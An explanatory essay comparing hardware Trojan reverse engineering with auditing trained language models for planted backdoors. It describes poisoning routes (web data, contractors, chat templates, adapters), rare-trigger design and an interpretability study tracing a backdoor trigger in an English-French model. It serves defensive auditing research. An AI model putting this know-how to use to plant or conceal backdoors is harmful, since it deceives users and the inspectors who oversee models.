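# Reverse engineering untrusted hardware as a model for auditing trained neural networks

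## Background: what an inspector of an untrusted chip or model is looking for

Reverse engineering means finding out how a finished product works by examining it, usually without help from its maker. Companies reverse engineer chips to check for patent infringement, study a competitor or learn why a part failed. Security engineers do it when they do not fully trust a chip's source, because ordinary testing can show that the chip does what it should but not that it does nothing else.

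Anyone who downloads a trained neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers, is in much the same position. The model may do well on every test and still contain a function that its maker, or someone who had access to it along the way, added on purpose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to explain what happens inside networks, describes the same three steps for an engine, a piece of software or a neural network: break the object into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, then test the hypotheses. The inspector starts with different material in each case.

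### From transistor to device

A chip is a piece of silicon containing a very large number of transistors, which are tiny switches that a voltage turns on or off. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, a circuit that computes one simple function of its inputs. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. Other small groups of transistors form registers, which hold a value until the next tick of the chip's clock. Designers take gates and registers from a library of ready-made "standard cells", so the same types of cell recur all over the chip.

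Designers write code that describes which registers the chip has and how data moves between them. Software translates this code into a netlist, which lists the circuit's gates and storage elements and the connections between them. Other software then positions every gate and routes every wire to produce the layout, a geometric drawing of each layer of the chip. The layout goes to the factory as a file, usually in the GDSII format. The company whose name is on the chip combines its own blocks of circuitry with blocks it buys from outside design houses, as Rostami, Koushanfar and colleagues (2013) point out in *Hardware Security*.

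The factory, or foundry, forms the transistors on a silicon wafer and adds layers of metal wiring on top. After testing, each bare chip (the die) goes into a protective package, where fine wires connect it to the package's pins. The package then goes onto a circuit board beside other chips. The last addition is the firmware, the stored software that runs the device's hardware, which the maker can still replace after the sale.

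An inspector who has only the finished device must follow this path in reverse, removing the package, stripping and imaging the layers one at a time, and working out the netlist from the images. According to *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Fyrbiak, Strauß et al., 2019), the recovered netlist lacks the names, comments, module boundaries and module hierarchy of the designers' netlist. Still, when the recovered netlist contains an AND gate, the inspector knows what that gate computes.

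### From architecture to behaviour

A neural network is a long calculation. Its architecture fixes the form of the calculation: how many layers there are, how many units each layer has, which units feed which. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit computes

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the numbers coming in, the w's and b are numbers that training has set, and f is some fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The w's and b's of the whole network are its weights. The result a is an activation, an intermediate value that exists only while the network processes a particular input. Behaviour is what comes out at the far end. For an image classifier that is a label, and for a language model it is a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one.

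A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets a network's weights. It starts with random values and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the network's error on examples. Large language models are trained in stages, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. Pretraining on enormous quantities of internet text teaches the model to predict the next token. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller, better set of example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly.

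The recipient of an untrusted model gets a file of weights, a description of the architecture and a few accessories, such as the template that formats a conversation. Unlike a chip, the model can be inspected without acid or a microscope. The inspector can read every weight exactly, run the model as often as the budget allows and record every activation. Chip inspectors struggle to identify all the components, whereas model inspectors have them from the start but don't know what counts as a meaningful part. Sharkey and colleagues explain that the obvious units of the architecture make poor parts to study because a single neuron seems to respond to several kinds of thing, and one representation may span several layers.

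### Where tampering gets in

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, and someone can insert one at almost any point from design to delivery. At the design stage, the attacker might be the supplier of a purchased circuit block or a member of the design team. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) also lists the vendors of the design software. All of these attackers work on code or netlists, so they can add a Trojan the same way they would add any other function.

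An attacker at the foundry is more constrained, seeing only the physical layout and having to find empty space on the die for the extra gates (*T-TER*, 2019). Trojans inserted there therefore tend to be small, and are expected to consist of a comparator or a few registers (*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, 2022). The 2022 paper also lists packaging as a stage at which Trojans can be inserted.

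Transport gets less attention in this literature, but someone who intercepts a shipment could swap a chip, solder a component onto the board or load altered firmware, and none of these changes would appear in the design file. Firmware updates pose a similar risk for as long as the device is in use, since whoever controls the update can change what the device does long after it was inspected. The nearest well-known case is the SolarWinds hack, discovered in December 2020, in which attackers reached government agencies and private companies through a software supplier.

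Attackers can tamper with a model at several stages of its development, some of which are open to outsiders. Pretraining text comes from the public web, so an attacker can plant material there without access to the developer. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and NIST describes how an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes. The people who supply human feedback could also interfere. An insider, or an intruder with enough access, can alter the training code or the weights instead of the data. A rarer method is to build a malicious component into the architecture itself. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe this method in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*,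 the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden functions in models.

Attackers can also tamper with a model during distribution. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, often passes through several hands. Third parties quantize it (store each weight with fewer bits, so that the model fits on a smaller machine), repackage it and publish it again. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) is about attackers who hide a backdoor in the conversation template without changing the weights. People also share adapters, small sets of extra weights that they merge into a model to change its behaviour. A malicious adapter's backdoor can survive the merge, according to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025).

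Later stages of production do not necessarily remove what an attacker inserted earlier. NIST cites attacks in which a backdoor in a pretrained model persists after the user fine-tunes the model. For chips, *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023) observes that the earlier an attacker inserts a Trojan, the cheaper the attack and the broader its impact.

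### Trigger and payload

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions its maker chose. The trigger is the input or condition that activates it, and the payload is what happens then.

*AdaTest* (2022) gives a hardware example with two gates. The trigger is an AND gate that takes its inputs from several wires inside the circuit. Its output goes to the payload, an XOR gate in the path of a signal that the chip uses. An XOR gate outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ, so the signal passes through unchanged as long as the AND gate outputs 0. When the AND gate outputs 1, the signal flips and the chip computes something wrong.

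Testing misses this trigger because random inputs rarely set it off. If the AND gate has k inputs, and each is independently 1 half the time, a random test sets off the trigger with probability 1/2ᵏ. For 32 inputs that is about one in 4.3 billion, so a tester who runs a million tests a second will hit it in a little over an hour on average. For 64 inputs the average wait is more than half a million years. A competent attacker also picks wires that are rarely 1, and keeps the extra gates away from the paths that limit the chip's speed so that they barely affect its side channels (physical traces of its activity, such as timing, power use and electromagnetic emission).

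A Trojan's trigger can be inside the chip. In a time bomb, the trigger is a counter. If it counts the ticks of a one-gigahertz clock and fires at 2⁴⁸, the chip behaves normally for a little over three days of continuous running, longer than most testers will leave it on. Some Trojans have no trigger at all. *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (2022) points out that these always-on Trojans must avoid functional effects to stay hidden.

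Reese and colleagues describe a language model backdoor whose trigger is a fixed word or short phrase somewhere in the user's question. The model answers normally unless the phrase is present, in which case it still answers correctly but then adds the payload, an advertisement for a fictional product related to the question. Guessing the phrase is no easier than guessing the state of 32 wires, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ different three-token phrases, and that count excludes triggers that depend on the meaning or context of a conversation.

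An inspector with a good enough image of the chip could locate the AND gate. In the model, usually no single weight is the trigger or the payload, because training has distributed both across weights that presumably also contribute to the model's normal behavior.

### Matching the design, and trusting it

An inspector wants to know whether the chip or model matches its design, and whether that design was honest. People often confuse these two questions, but answering them requires different evidence.

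If the foundry adds the two gates, the chip no longer matches its design file, and a careful enough comparison of the silicon with the file will reveal them. But if the supplier of a bought-in block wrote the same two gates into the block's code, the foundry builds exactly what it received, so every chip contains the Trojan and still matches the file. Only someone who reads the design and asks what each part is for could notice it.

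*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* makes the same distinction. Analysts can find design-stage Trojans by examining the netlist or the layout file. After tampering at the foundry, every chip is suspect and there is no golden reference to compare it with, meaning a chip, layout or model that the inspector trusts to be clean. A company that designed its own chip can still use its design file as the reference if it can image the silicon well enough, but someone who bought another company's chip typically has no such file.

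It is sometimes very easy to check that a model matches the one its developer released. If the developer publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, the user can recompute it and confirm that the download is identical. However, legitimate changes to the file, such as quantizing the model, also change the hash. A matching hash also doesn't show that the developer is honest, since a developer who trained a backdoor into a model can publish a valid hash of it.

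The user also can't check the model by training it again and comparing the weights. Training starts from random numbers, so even two honest runs of the same recipe can give different results. Reese and colleagues note that the models they trained from scratch, each from a different random seed, had significantly different weights. Unless the developer hands over everything used in training, including the seed, and the whole run is reproducible, a network has no equivalent of a chip's design file.

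### The missing specification

To judge whether a design can be trusted, an inspector needs a specification of what it should contain. Chips usually come with one, or at least their designers have one. *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* defines a hardware Trojan as a deliberate modification that creates unwanted functionality outside the defined specification. Rostami and colleagues add that a buyer and the supplier of a block can also agree on a set of security properties, which the buyer then verifies. The specification may be incomplete or available only to the maker, but in principle somebody could look up the reason for each gate.

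A trained network has nothing comparable. Sharkey and colleagues write that its capabilities "are not designed by humans"; developers design the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025) repeats a remark by his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers do write down how they want a model to behave, sometimes at great length, but these documents describe the model's answers and don't specify what any neuron should do. An inspector who finds a strange mechanism therefore has no grounds for saying that it doesn't belong.

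This makes it harder to say what counts as a find. Reese and colleagues define a trojan in a network as a backdoor that makes it behave in a specific way in response to a specific trigger, but they concede that a network that keeps getting one category wrong may contain a trojan, or its developers may just have trained it badly. Networks also learn shortcuts that nobody planted, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can exploit these "natural trojans". Because odd associations are normal in a network, they are less suspicious than an AND gate that serves nothing in a chip's specification.

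### What it takes for a method to carry over

A hardware method carries over to models only if the model's inspector has the same kind of access as the chip's inspector, has a comparable reference, knows the method's error rate and has the resources to use it. Both inspectors look inside an object for things that should not be there, but that resemblance is too loose to show that a particular method will carry over.

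Access is the simplest to check. An inspector with black-box access can only query the system, while one with white-box access can also examine its internals. NIST uses these terms more strictly, to describe what an attacker knows, and classifies someone who has the weights but not the training data as "gray-box". A method that depends on opening the chip may have a counterpart for an open-weight model, but it has none for a model that users can reach only through a web service.

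The reference must also be comparable to the item being inspected. Chips made from one layout should have the same circuit, so any difference between them is worth investigating. Two clean models from separate training runs differ almost everywhere. A model fine-tuned from a public base model is a more promising case, because the base is related to it, though not identical.

Rostami and colleagues define two error measures: the probability of detection, which is the share of Trojans that a technique finds, and the probability of false alarm, which is the share of clean designs that it wrongly flags. When backdoors are rare, even a low probability of false alarm can make most flags wrong. If one model in a set of 1,000 contains a backdoor, a detector with a 90% probability of detection and a 5% probability of false alarm will flag about 50 clean models and probably the bad one, so fewer than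 2 flags in 100 are correct.

Many detectors give a score instead of a verdict. Researchers often evaluate these detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen tampered chip or model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. They have to measure this, or any other performance figure, on chips or models they already know to be clean or tampered with. The result applies to the kinds of tampering in that test, and an attacker can use a different kind.

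Fyrbiak and colleagues hold that reverse engineering a chip will always succeed given sufficient resources, so the question is how much time and money it takes. It is far from clear that any amount would be enough for a large network. Models do have one advantage for the inspector, which is that every copy of a weights file is the same model, so one inspection covers all identical copies, though not the next version. Delayering a chip destroys it, and the inspector has to assume that the rest of the batch resembles the sample.

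## Recovering the circuit of an unknown chip

Reverse engineering a chip consists of recovering the netlist and working out what it computes. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey of the field so far, reviews 187 peer-reviewed papers on these tasks. Each step uses the output of the one before, so a speck of dust in the laboratory can cause a wrong connection in the netlist.

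### From package to images

The inspector first removes the package to expose the die, a step called decapsulation. Most packages are plastic, which acid dissolves. The die usually survives because a thin layer, often silicon dioxide, seals its front. Some packages have a top that comes off mechanically, and where several dies sit under one metal lid, the inspector mills the lid away.

Next the inspector often sacrifices a die by cutting straight down through it. The cross-section shows the material and thickness of every layer, which helps the inspector choose how to remove them. The inspector then starts delayering another die, removing one layer at a time. Liquid chemicals can etch a layer away, an abrasive can grind it off, or a beam of ions can knock atoms from its surface.

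A modern processor has more than 15 layers of wiring (Levi and Aeppli, 2022, *The Naked Chip*), and each has to come off evenly, which is hard because a layer is very wide for its thickness. The edges of the die tend to etch too far, and mechanical stress can warp it (Wallat, Albartus and colleagues, 2019, *Highway to HAL*). Leftover material hides part of the next layer, and removing too much destroys wires before the inspector has imaged them. Fyrbiak and colleagues warn that a single scratch from dust sometimes ruins a sample. A perfect result therefore takes several samples of the same chip.

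The inspector images each layer before removing it. The wires of a modern chip are too fine for an optical microscope, because light cannot resolve details much smaller than its wavelength. A scanning electron microscope instead sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and measures the electrons that come off it. Some are beam electrons that bounce back from the material, and these show metal clearly against the surrounding insulation. Others are knocked loose from the surface and show its relief, which is better for imaging transistors. The right settings differ between microscopes, even for the same layer of the same chip. Material left over from delayering can also build up charge under the beam and spoil the image.

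### From images to netlist

An electron microscope can image only a small part of a layer at a time, so the inspector takes a grid of overlapping pictures. Software stitches them together by lining up neighbouring pictures where they overlap and then adjusting the whole mosaic. If one picture is out of place by the width of a wire, the wires at its edge join the wrong wires in the next picture. The software also stacks the finished layers, stretching each image until chosen points match those on the next layer.

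The next step is segmentation, in which the software marks every wire, transistor and via (a vertical connection between two layers). People used to do this by hand on printed images. In the transistor layers, the same standard cells recur, so an analyst can now work out what each type of cell does and have software look for copies of it across the die.

Many researchers now use neural networks for segmentation, but these need many labelled images, which are slow to produce. Some researchers make artificial training images from design files. Even so, a network trained on one chip often does badly on another, because the shapes, materials and microscope settings differ. Karadağ and colleagues expect that people will always have to correct some of the output by hand.

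Software can also correct some errors by applying the factory's design rules. For example, if a wire looks narrower than the rules allow, the image is probably wrong. The correction is still a guess, and it assumes the chip follows the rules.

The software extracts the netlist by following each wire from cell to cell through the vias. If it has matched the cells to a library, the library lists what each one computes. Otherwise, the software must derive each cell's function from its individual transistors.

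Researchers often measure segmentation accuracy by how many pixels the software labels correctly. This can be misleading, because a gap of a few pixels can cut a wire in two, and a bridge of a few pixels can join two separate wires. Counting only the errors that change the circuit electrically is a better measure, but few researchers use it. Even if the software gets 99.99% of connections right, a netlist with a million connections has 100 wrong ones. A Trojan can be as small as one of these errors, so the inspector has to find out whether each oddity is a Trojan or an error caused by something like a speck of dust.

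### Imaging a chip with X-rays

X-rays pass through metal and silicon, so they can image the layers without removing them. In a technique called ptychography, the sample moves through an X-ray beam in steps so small that the illuminated spots overlap. A detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each spot, and software computes the structure that best fits all the patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

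*High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz, 2024) describes X-ray imaging at a record resolution of 4 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The X-rays left the sample intact, but the team had first cut it out of a chip with an ion beam, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. The sample was less than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across.

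Levi and Aeppli wanted to scan chips without cutting them up. The X-rays they used can penetrate only about 30 micrometres of a chip, so the beam can pass through it at an angle but not edge-on. In an early test, a square 300 micrometres wide took 30 hours to scan at a resolution of 500 nanometres. At 19 nanometres, a patch 40 micrometres wide took 60 hours. At that rate, a chip one centimetre square would take more than 400 years.

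Levi and Aeppli expected brighter X-ray sources and better optics to deliver up to 10,000 times as many X-rays, enough to survey a chip of that size at 250 nanometres in less than 30 hours. But the finest wires in current processors are only tens of nanometres apart, so a survey at 250 nanometres would not yield a netlist. In USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024), Levi said that, after a few upgrades, there was "no real barrier" to offering non-destructive reverse engineering as a service. This forecast comes from one of the technique's developers and also depends on more intense X-rays.

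Computing the image can take longer than the scan. In *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging*, researchers scanned a piece of a chip measuring about 25 by 93 by 4 micrometres in 12.5 hours. The first stage of computing a reference image then took 362 hours on eight graphics processors. The researchers were looking for a faster method that uses a neural network.

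All of these scans used a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that few inspectors can use on demand. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) instead generated X-rays with a modified electron microscope. They imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a chip in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours using their older detector. The resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres was good enough for this chip, which came from the 130-nanometre generation. (Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation by a length, and smaller numbers mean newer, denser chips.) They first had to thin the chip until only six layers of circuitry remained. *BeST* (2026) also used a thinned chip, a commercial 40-nanometre microcontroller, and imaged only one region of it. X-rays may already help an inspector check a small area against a design file, but recovering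 the full circuit of a modern chip still requires delayering it.

### A chip whose circuit is in a file

The inspector can skip the imaging if the chip is a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA. An FPGA leaves the factory as a grid of general-purpose parts that can form almost any circuit. Many of these parts are look-up tables, tiny memories that store an output for every combination of inputs. A configuration file fills in the tables and sets the switches that connect them. Images of the silicon would show the grid but not the circuit, so the inspector needs the file.

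The most common FPGAs lose their configuration when powered off and reload it from a file at the next start. This file must therefore be stored elsewhere in the device, and an inspector can copy it from a memory chip, record it on its way to the FPGA, or find it in the firmware. Many manufacturers offer encryption for these files, but researchers have broken several of the schemes.

Manufacturers usually keep the file format secret as well. Wallat and colleagues describe how to decode it. The analyst uses the manufacturer's design software to make files for two circuits that differ in a single element, and notes which bits change. After many repetitions, the analyst has a database that translates bits into gates and connections. Some papers claim to have decoded a format perfectly, but Karadağ and colleagues point out that the tests behind these claims were very small, including one that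 used a circuit that adds two 3-bit numbers.

Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, applied this approach to an FPGA in Apple's iPhone 7. The chip is called Maggie in Apple's firmware, and people had speculated widely about its purpose. Leaked circuit diagrams, patents and the firmware indicated that it controls the Taptic Engine, which vibrates to make the phone's motionless home button feel as if it clicks. The team did not know how the chip controlled the engine. They wanted to find out how hard it would be for a competitor to steal the design, and were not looking for a Trojan.

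Apple distributes Maggie's configuration file unencrypted in the phone's public firmware. The team converted it into a netlist of 5,046 gates, including 3,241 look-up tables, 1,342 flip-flops (which store one bit each), 18 blocks of memory, and four units for multiplying and adding. The database was incomplete, so 36 connections had no source or no destination. The team repaired these by hand later, when they understood the surrounding circuitry better.

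This is the hardware case most like a downloaded neural network. The inspector starts with a file that contains almost the whole design, and the hard part is understanding it.

### Sorting the gates

A recovered netlist is often called a "sea of gates". To analyze theirs, Klix and colleagues used HAL, a free program that displays a netlist as a graph and lets analysts write plug-ins to search it. Speith, Langheinrich and colleagues (2025) report in *HAL* that 23 academic publications have used the program since its first version, and that they know of no other publicly maintained tool for analyzing netlists in this way.

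Analysts start by partitioning the circuit, or sorting its gates into groups that belong together. The software that turned the original design into gates dropped the module boundaries and may have merged logic across them. It also discarded the information about which bits make up a number and in what order. Analysts have to infer all this from patterns in the circuit. Gates in the same module tend to have more connections to each other than to the rest of the circuit, and flip-flops that hold the bits of one number usually share control signals and neighbours.

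The next step is module identification, in which the analyst finds out what each group of gates does. Software can compare a group with a library of known circuits, or use a solver to check a hypothesis such as "this group adds two numbers". If the solver confirms the hypothesis, it holds for every possible input. The analyst still can't be sure that the software chose the right gates for the group.

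The team first tidied Maggie's netlist by removing duplicate gates and breaking complicated look-up tables into simpler parts, which left 5,496 gates. Automated methods then assigned 3,251 gates to registers, arithmetic circuits and multiplexers (switches that select one of several inputs). The team sorted another 1,319 by hand, bringing the total to 83% and leaving 926 gates ungrouped. They also worked out the bit order for 71% of the groups of connections that needed one.

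Control logic, the circuitry that decides which operation happens when, was the hardest part. It typically consists of state machines, which are circuits that step through a series of states. A state machine's next state depends on its current one, so its gates form a loop, and many published methods look for small, separate loops. In Maggie, more than 5,000 gates belonged to a single loop. The team had to examine the control logic by hand and often could not tell where one state machine ended and another began.

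### Recovering the algorithm and what it is for

Klix and colleagues got around this problem by watching the circuit work. They built a small adapter board that sat between Maggie and the phone's circuit board and recorded every signal entering or leaving the chip. They then fed the recorded inputs into a simulation of the netlist, where they could see the value on every wire at every moment. They therefore only had to consider the states that the chip actually passed through, a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

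The simulation showed that the four multiply-and-add units did almost all the calculations. The team spent many weeks tracing each number at every step back to its source. This gave them a set of equations, which they turned into a short Python program. Given the recorded inputs, the program produced the same outputs as the real chip.

The team still didn't understand why the chip did these calculations. They gave the program to an expert in signal processing, who didn't need to know about the netlist. The expert recognised standard filters and a feedback controller. One part of the circuit estimates the position and speed of the moving part that produces the vibration, and another compares the estimate with the desired movement and corrects the difference. The team recovered the exact numerical settings of the filters and the controller. They were less sure of some details, such as the purpose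 of a table that seems to convert sensor readings into a position.

The whole project took months. The paper has 12 authors, two of them from Germany's federal criminal police, but does not report how many hours each person worked. Much of the time went into writing new software, which others can now reuse. The team also automated the tracing of numbers through the simulation, and repeating that part of the work on Maggie took days instead of weeks.

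The researchers could not compare their results with Apple's original design, so they tested the improved methods on a published signal-processing circuit of 1,044 gates. The software assigned more than 95% of the gates to groups and identified all 17 arithmetic circuits it searched for. An expert then correctly identified the circuit from the recovered program, without having been told what it was. The whole process took a few days. However, the test circuit was small and similar to Maggie, and the methods generally did worse on processors, where the same wires serve many different operations.

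The recovered program matched the recordings, but this does not show that Maggie is free of Trojans. A program that omitted a Trojan would also have matched if the Trojan's trigger did not occur while the team was recording. To rule out a Trojan, the team would have had to account for the 926 leftover gates and all of the control logic.

Speith and colleagues give an example in which a Trojan is much easier to find. They assume that someone has added it to the part of a chip that encrypts data. HAL finds the encryption circuit automatically, recovers its registers and draws the connections between them. The drawing shows a direct path from the register that holds the secret key to the output, which an encryption circuit should never have. An analyst examines the path and finds that the chip leaks the key when it receives a particular message. The analyst can recognize the path as suspicious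 because they know what an encryption circuit should look like. An unnecessary connection is harder to spot in a circuit whose purpose is unclear.

### How far the published methods reach

The review by Karadağ and colleagues shows that published research is well behind the chip industry. Most of the imaging papers that specify a manufacturing generation cover the 180 to 28 nanometre generations, which the industry introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four cover FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin that came into use around 2012, and none covers gate-all-around transistors, which arrived around 2022 and are now in production. Another 39 papers do not specify a generation.

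Governments and private companies may be able to do more. Speith and colleagues write that much of this work happens in private, so outsiders largely do not know what the best laboratories can do. They also know of companies and government bodies that use HAL, but cannot name them.

The cost and labour involved are equally hard to estimate. Karadağ and colleagues mention "multi-million-dollar" equipment for preparing and imaging samples, but don't say what inspecting a single chip costs. Fyrbiak and colleagues called measuring the effort of reverse engineering an unsolved problem, partly because it depends so much on the analyst's skill. The months spent on Maggie give some idea of the labour, but that team never had to open a chip, and its netlist was small compared with the hundreds of thousands of gates that analysts often face.

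A more serious problem is that researchers have mostly tested netlist extraction and netlist analysis separately. Almost all published analysis methods assume an error-free netlist, which is unrealistic for one extracted from images. Simulation is especially vulnerable because one wrong connection can change every value that depends on it. The method that worked on Maggie might therefore fail on a chip of the same size if the netlist came from microscope images.

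The published results are also hard to check. Only 31 of the 187 papers reported making code, images or other material public. Karadağ and colleagues tried to obtain and use all of it, spending at least six hours on each item before giving up. They had enough to test the results of 18 papers and could reproduce the key results of seven, including the Maggie study.

Most of the other 180 papers (96%) had published nothing to test, and where an attempt failed, the main reason was missing data or software. These papers aren't necessarily wrong, but outsiders usually can't verify the error rates that researchers report. Government agencies have the same difficulty with the contractors they hire to inspect chips. Karadağ and colleagues write that the agencies have to take the findings on trust because the contractors' tools and data are proprietary.

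## Reading the mechanism of a planted backdoor in a language model

An inspector can read every weight of an open-weight model exactly, so, unlike a chip analyst, they only have to work out what the parts do. That is harder for a network than for a chip. As Anthropic explained in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023), researchers know what arithmetic each neuron performs, but not why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see.

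### Looking for gates and modules

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that passes through the layers in order. Each layer adds to it in two steps. First, attention brings in information from other tokens. Then a block of neurons, called the MLP, takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), each neuron contributes one fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation.

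A neuron is harder to understand than a logic gate, although it is the obvious counterpart in a language model because a model has many neurons and they all follow the same simple formula. An AND gate has two inputs that can only be 0 or 1, so a four-row table describes it completely. A neuron in a large model has thousands of inputs, each of which can be almost any number, so it is hard to tell from its formula which texts will activate it. Researchers usually find out by running a lot of text through the model and reading the passages that activate the neuron most strongly.

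It is even less clear what would count as a module in a language model. Researchers use the word "circuit" for a group of components that perform a task together, but *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the field still lacks a clear account of what a circuit is and where one ends. Netlist analysts also struggle to find the boundaries between modules, but they know that the designers divided the hardware into them.

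### One job per neuron, or several

For years, most researchers thought neurons responded to too many unrelated things to be studied one at a time. The best-known example is a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts, as long as those concepts don't interfere with each other.

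Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the model's activations at one location as a sum:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction learned by the autoencoder, and each h measures how strongly its direction is present. Researchers call these directions features. Training pushes most of the h's to zero for any given token, in the hope that each remaining feature stands for something a person can recognise. The sum only approximates x, so using the autoencoder adds back an extraction step with its own errors, which having the exact weights seemed to make unnecessary.

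In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that much of the field, including himself, misread the evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which an image classifier seemed to store its representation of a car among unrelated dog neurons, for later neurons to retrieve. He now says that no later neuron retrieves it, and he attributes most of the classifier's confusing structure to its architecture. In a version with some ordinary improvements but the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

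For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Some jobs look unrelated until one knows their history. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as a single job. By comparison, a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

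His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) provided further evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of a model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's average prediction error by just 2.9%. Using short descriptions of the neurons written by AI agents, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The team accepts that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

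Neurons also seem to have more consistent roles when we look at what they contribute as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that responds to two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of one of the Gospels, but adds the name "John" for both. They found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

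In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The number matters more than the share because an inspector has to read the neurons.

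These results are encouraging for understanding a model's normal behaviour, but less so for finding a backdoor. A million neurons have two million poles, so if only 2% resist explanation, 40,000 remain unexplained. The tests also use ordinary text, in which the trigger almost never occurs, so a neuron that matters only for the backdoor would look unimportant. testingthewaters (2026) similarly argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the choice of prompts matters because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems that nobody has seen yet.

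### A phrase that makes a model switch to French

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied harmless backdoors with known triggers in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models. When an English prompt ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French. "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

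Earlier experiments had traced the French trigger through the version with 8 billion weights (8B). Attention in the early layers gathers information about the whole phrase at its last token. The signal then travels through the middle layers in a form missed by ordinary language probes, which are simple linear classifiers trained to detect the language from a network's activations. The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into French words. The whole signal passes through that one token's position, but corrupting everything there can also damage the model's normal abilities. Antoun and colleagues hoped that sparse autoencoders would split the signal into smaller parts.

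They trained autoencoders on the residual stream, the output of attention and the output of the MLP. They then compared how the features responded to English prompts with the trigger, ordinary requests for a translation, and random training text without the trigger. The translation requests were an important control, because a feature that responds to them as well probably represents French or translation in general. The team scored each feature by

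F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the feature's activations that come from triggered prompts, and R is the share of triggered prompts that activate it. A perfect detector scores 1.

To test whether a feature also controlled the behaviour, the team ablated it. They set its h to zero, put the reconstructed activations back into the model and counted how often the trigger still worked. They also tried steering, adding a multiple of the feature's direction d to the activations when there was no trigger, to see whether the model would switch language anyway.

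At layer 15 of the 8B model, the team found near-perfect detectors of the trigger at all three locations, using autoencoders whose training text contained extra examples of it. But one attention feature with an F1 of 1.0 had almost no effect on the behaviour. Steering with it produced French only 1% of the time, and ablating it did not reduce the switching at all.

In the residual stream, by contrast, the top detector in the best French run had an F1 of 0.9989. Steering with one of the selected features produced French 89% of the time, and ablating the selected features cut the trigger's success rate from 82% to 3%. For German, ablation cut the success rate from 92% to zero, but steering at different layers never produced German more than 1% of the time. German made up less than 1% of the model's training text, which may be why one feature was not enough to produce it.

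In the final layer, the best French feature responded to 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from such prompts. Ablation there did not help, as the model switched to French 71% of the time before and 77% after. By that point the model is already about to write French, and the feature reflects this. An inspector who finds a feature that responds to a trigger may therefore have good evidence of a backdoor without having found the part to remove.

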